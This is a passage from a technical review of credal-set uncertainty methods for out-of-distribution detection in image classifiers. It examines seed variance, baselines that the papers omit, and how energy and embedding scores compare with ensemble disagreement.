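With ten networks against CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues report 92.1 ± 0.0 for CreDRO and 91.1 ± 0.1 for the wrapper (± standard deviation over three runs). With three runs per method, a two-sided t-test at the 5% level requires a difference of about 2.3 standard deviations, or 0.2 points here. CreDRO's lead is more than four times that, yet it disappeared when another group retrained the methods.

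The test covers less than readers care about. New random seeds change the starting weights and the order of the training images, but the code, the recipe and the test images stay the same. Averaging ten networks also removes much of the effect of random starts, so the ensembles' scores barely vary from run to run. The wrapper's three ten-network scores against SVHN (94.6, 95.3 and 97.1) have a standard deviation of 1.3 between papers, compared with 0.3 within the CreDRO paper and the October re-run.

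The AUROC also depends on which images were sampled for the test set. For an AUROC of 0.918 on 10,000 familiar and 10,000 foreign images, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Running more seeds would not reveal this error, because every run uses the same test images. Comparing two methods on the same images cancels part of the error, and the more similar their mistakes are, the more of it cancels.

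Even the spread between seeds is poorly known after three runs. If three results have a standard deviation of 0.3, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.9. Pairing the runs helps, but not enough with so few. If two methods are equally good, one of them will win all three paired runs a quarter of the time. With six pairs, the chance that one method wins them all falls to 3%.

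Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, do run t-tests to compare their own detector with ten older uncertainty methods, including MC dropout. But they also use three seeds, so their tests have the same limitation. Their networks reach at most 86.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well below the roughly 95% in the credal experiments.

A fair test of CreDRO against the wrapper would use one code base and change only the share of each batch on which a member trains. Member i of both ensembles would get the same starting weights and the same order of images. The experimenters would repeat this at least ten times without reusing any network, and publish the difference from each run. They would tune any settings on foreign images that do not appear in the final test, and score the ordinary ensemble by the entropy of its average prediction as well as by mutual information. They would also need a second architecture,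 and preferably a second laboratory.

This test is feasible. Hofman and colleagues needed around 5 hours to train an ensemble on CIFAR-10, so training ten ensembles of each kind would take about 100 GPU hours, a fifteenth of what their whole benchmark used. On ImageNet, at 25 hours per ensemble, the same test would take 500 GPU hours.

### Which rivals the papers include

The margins over older methods are a separate problem because many credal papers leave those methods out of their comparisons. The table shows which non-credal baselines appear in the OOD detection tests.

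| Experiments | Deep ensemble | MC dropout | Variational network | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBDL | no | no | yes | no |
| CreDE | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Credal wrapper | yes | no | yes | no |
| CreRL | no | no | no | no |
| EffCre | no | no | no | no |
| CreDRO | yes | no | no | no |
| Sets against samples | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CreWare | no | no | no | no |
| probly benchmark | yes | yes | yes | yes |

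Only the probly benchmark includes a Laplace approximation. The papers on CreRL, EffCre and CreWare also leave out deep ensembles, the standard alternative, so their OOD results can show that one credal method beats another but not that credal sets beat deep ensembles.

A baseline can also be weak because of how it is scored. The sub-ensemble in the probly benchmark has ten last layers on top of one shared network. On CIFAR-10, its mutual information scores 50.2 against near OOD images and 49.8 against far ones, which is chance level. Its total uncertainty still works well for rejection, with an area under the curve of 99.4 compared with 99.3 for the single network. The sub-ensemble's predictions clearly contain useful uncertainty, but mutual information doesn't capture it because last layers that share a network hardly disagree in an informative way.

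Several settings were chosen using the OOD test sets. CreRL's reported results use the best of a range of thresholds tried on the same five OOD datasets that appear in the paper's main table. Wang and colleagues also report the best results for CreRL and credal ensembling, which, if anything, favours these rivals of CreDRO. If seven settings are equally good and each score has an error of 0.2 points, the best of the seven will look about 0.3 points too good. That is much less than the 1.5-point effect on CIFAR-100 of changing CreRL's threshold from 1 to 0.95, but as large as many gaps between methods.

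For the October re-run, the Munich group set CreRL and EffCre to 0.95 and described this as the best value in the original detection tests, although both methods had done better at 1. CreRL scores 91.3 against CIFAR-100 at 0.95, and 91.7 at 1 in the probly benchmark. Using 0.95 slightly inflates CreWare's lead over the group's own older methods, but doesn't affect its lead over the wrapper, which has no such setting.

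The members' accuracy matters more than these settings. Wang and colleagues list accuracies for all twenty members of each ensemble on familiar test images. For credal ensembling, accuracy falls from 95.5% in the first position to 87.2% in the last. The method sorts its members separately for each image by distance from the average, so the last position almost certainly holds the most distant prediction. As with the rebuilt CBDL, wrong predictions on familiar images cause false alarms, so better-trained members improve detection whatever credal idea the ensemble uses.

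Special training adds much less time than doubling the ensemble. In timings by Wang and colleagues, five ordinary members took 6,260 seconds to train, and CreDRO added 5% to that, CreRL 7% and CreDE 8%. Going from five ordinary members to ten doubles the time, and it raised the wrapper's score against CIFAR-100 by 0.7 points. Training a single network instead of an ensemble saves far more time. CreWare, which uses one network, trains more than twenty times faster than CBDL on CIFAR-10.

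### Detectors that need only one network

Methods that use a single network's embeddings or raw class scores are serious rivals here, and most credal papers omit them. The energy score is a simple example. For class scores v₁, …, v_K before the softmax, it is

energy = −log Σ exp(v_k), summed over the classes k

A higher energy suggests that an image comes from outside the training distribution. The scores (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) give identical softmax outputs, with a probability of 0.987 for the first class, but their energies are −10.01 and −5.01. The softmax discards the overall level of the scores, so a credal set built from softmax outputs cannot recover it.

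Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the usual explanation for why ensembles detect foreign images, namely that their members disagree more about them. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and used nine foreign datasets, from similar ImageNet classes to colonoscopy frames and random noise. AUROC × 100:

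| Score | Networks | Average of nine datasets | Similar ImageNet classes | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 85.98 | 78.18 | 89.64 |
| Energy | 1 | 88.56 | 75.96 | 90.78 |
| Mutual information | 5 | 83.46 | 77.94 | 81.97 |
| Entropy of the average | 5 | 88.21 | 79.70 | 91.05 |
| Average of the members' entropies | 5 | 88.07 | 79.75 | 91.67 |
| Average of the members' energies | 5 | 90.16 | 77.60 | 92.43 |

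Mutual information is the only score in the table that measures disagreement alone, and with five networks it does worse than plain entropy does with one. The average of the members' entropies leaves out disagreement and does as well as the entropy of the average, which includes it.

Xia and Bouganis argue that the failure occurs because members can disagree strongly only if each is confident, and on foreign images they are often individually uncertain. With two classes, for example, an average entropy of 0.9 bits leaves at most 0.1 bits for mutual information. They attribute the ensemble's advantage to averaging, which cancels some of the members' differing detection errors. If they are right, averaging should improve any good score, and it improves the energy score by 1.6 points.

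The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. A ResNet had classified its images with confidence, so the ensemble members are confident enough to contradict one another. The ImageNet experiments on the credal wrapper and CreDE used no other out-of-distribution dataset, so they tested disagreement at that scale only on the dataset, out of nine, that suits it best.

The 2026 probly benchmark supports part of the finding. Hofman and colleagues train ten networks on all thousand ImageNet classes, and the ensemble's mutual information beats a single network by 0.6 points on near OOD images and 4.1 on far ones. A single network with temperature scaling does slightly better than the ensemble on near images but scores 1.7 points lower on far ones. The failure on iNaturalist therefore may not carry over to larger ensembles that start from pretrained weights. The benchmark cannot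 settle this, because Hofman and colleagues do not report the entropy of the average for detection and have not yet implemented energy scores. In 2022, switching an ordinary ensemble from mutual information to energy gained 6.7 points on average, while the wrapper's gain over mutual information on ImageNet in 2026 is 0.8 to 1.7. Energy scores are therefore the most important baseline missing from the 23 methods.

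Detectors based on embeddings have the best CIFAR-10 scores in several of these comparisons, but they differ a lot from one another. In the probly benchmark, DDU almost matches the deep ensemble on near OOD images for CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet it does much worse on near OOD images than an ordinary single network. CreWare led the October re-run, but the Munich group did not test it on ImageNet. When the group compressed CreWare's 45,000 stored training embeddings to as few as 1,000 representative points, detection stayed about the same, which suggests that CreWare mainly needs a coarse map of where the training data lie.

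EffCre uses one network's softmax output, and a short calculation shows what its interval widths measure. If t is small, shifting the score of class k by t changes its probability by about t · p_k(1 − p_k). Shifts from −t to +t therefore give an interval of width 2t · p_k(1 − p_k). If t is the same for every class, the widths add up to

2t · (1 − Σ p_k²)

which is the Brier uncertainty of the original softmax output, multiplied by a constant. EffCre's real shifts differ between classes and are not always small, so this is only an approximation. Against CIFAR-100, EffCre scores 87.9 by interval width in the October re-run, and the ordinary single network scores 87.2 in the probly benchmark. The credal set adds little to detection in this case.

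Ray and Srivastava review later work by Xia and Bouganis on networks that must reject both unfamiliar images and their own mistakes. In that work, many detectors that beat the highest softmax probability at finding unfamiliar images were worse at separating right from wrong answers on familiar ones.

### Whether OOD detection tests the right thing

Energy and embedding distance do well at OOD detection even though neither score estimates uncertainty about a label, which raises a doubt about the test itself. The Munich group cites a 2025 objection by Li and colleagues that Bayesian and ensemble methods measure uncertainty about which label is right, while OOD detection is about where the input came from.

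Suppose a network learns to tell trucks from ships, and every model that fits the training data relies on whether the object is on a road or on water. All of these models would call a tram a truck, so epistemic uncertainty about the label is low even though trams are not in the training classes. A truck on a ferry belongs to a familiar class but could make the same models disagree. A method that correctly reports low uncertainty for the tram and high uncertainty for the truck on the ferry loses AUROC points on both images when the benchmark tests out-of-distribution detection.

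Xia and Bouganis's result fits this objection. In their test, mutual information, the standard epistemic measure for ensembles, does worse than the entropy of a single network. Either mutual information is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty or detection is a poor test of it, and the AUROC alone is not enough to tell which.

The Munich group does not claim to resolve the problem, but points out that CreWare compares each input directly with the training data. This makes OOD detection a suitable test for CreWare, and puts it in the same category as DDU and other detectors based on distance or density.

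Wang and colleagues also make a more general reply, that sets express ignorance better than distributions do. A distribution must assign a plausibility to each candidate, while a set only separates plausible candidates from implausible ones. For a coin about which one knows nothing, a uniform distribution over the chance of heads implies a 10% probability that the chance exceeds 0.9, and a probability of one third for two heads in a row. A set that runs from 0 to 1 implies neither. This is a good argument about what a set can express, but the sets in most of these experiments run from the lowest to the highest output of ten or twenty networks, and nothing ensures that the networks' random starts lead them to every plausible answer.

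*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* includes an experiment where the difference affects a decision. An agent plans a car's route on a grid from recorded data. The short route crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so it ends in a crash 27% of the time. A long detour avoids the hazards. The records contain only k observations of each hazard cell. If they show no crash, the estimated crash probability is zero, and an agent that minimises its worst losses under that estimate drives into the hazard. The credal agent keeps every crash probability whose relative likelihood is at least 0.15. With no recorded crash, the highest probability it keeps is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The credal agent never crashed, for any k.

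This experiment compares a set with a single estimate, not a Bayesian distribution. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would predict a crash probability of 1/(k + 2) after k safe crossings, which is one third after one and one tenth after eight, so it would probably take the detour too. The group cites earlier work that plans with such a distribution over models but does not use that method as a baseline.

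Credal methods also offer control over coverage, whatever their AUROC. Lowering the threshold in CreRL, EffCre or CreWare enlarges the credal sets so that they contain more of the human label distributions, and a plain deep ensemble has no equivalent setting. The Munich group measured the trade-off between coverage and set size for CreWare on CIFAR-10H at eight thresholds between 0 and 1, and found that it kept high coverage with fairly small sets. But the threshold doesn't guarantee any particular coverage, so users have to check each setting against human labels. The group lists formal guarantees among its open questions.

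Conformal prediction can provide such a guarantee for a single network. The version in the probly package takes images that many people have labelled, measures how far the network's predictions are from the human distributions, and finds the distance within which the desired share of those distributions fall. The credal set for a new image is every distribution within that distance of the network's prediction. The method needs human label distributions, which few datasets have. It also uses the same distance for every image, so the distance can't be used to identify unfamiliar images.
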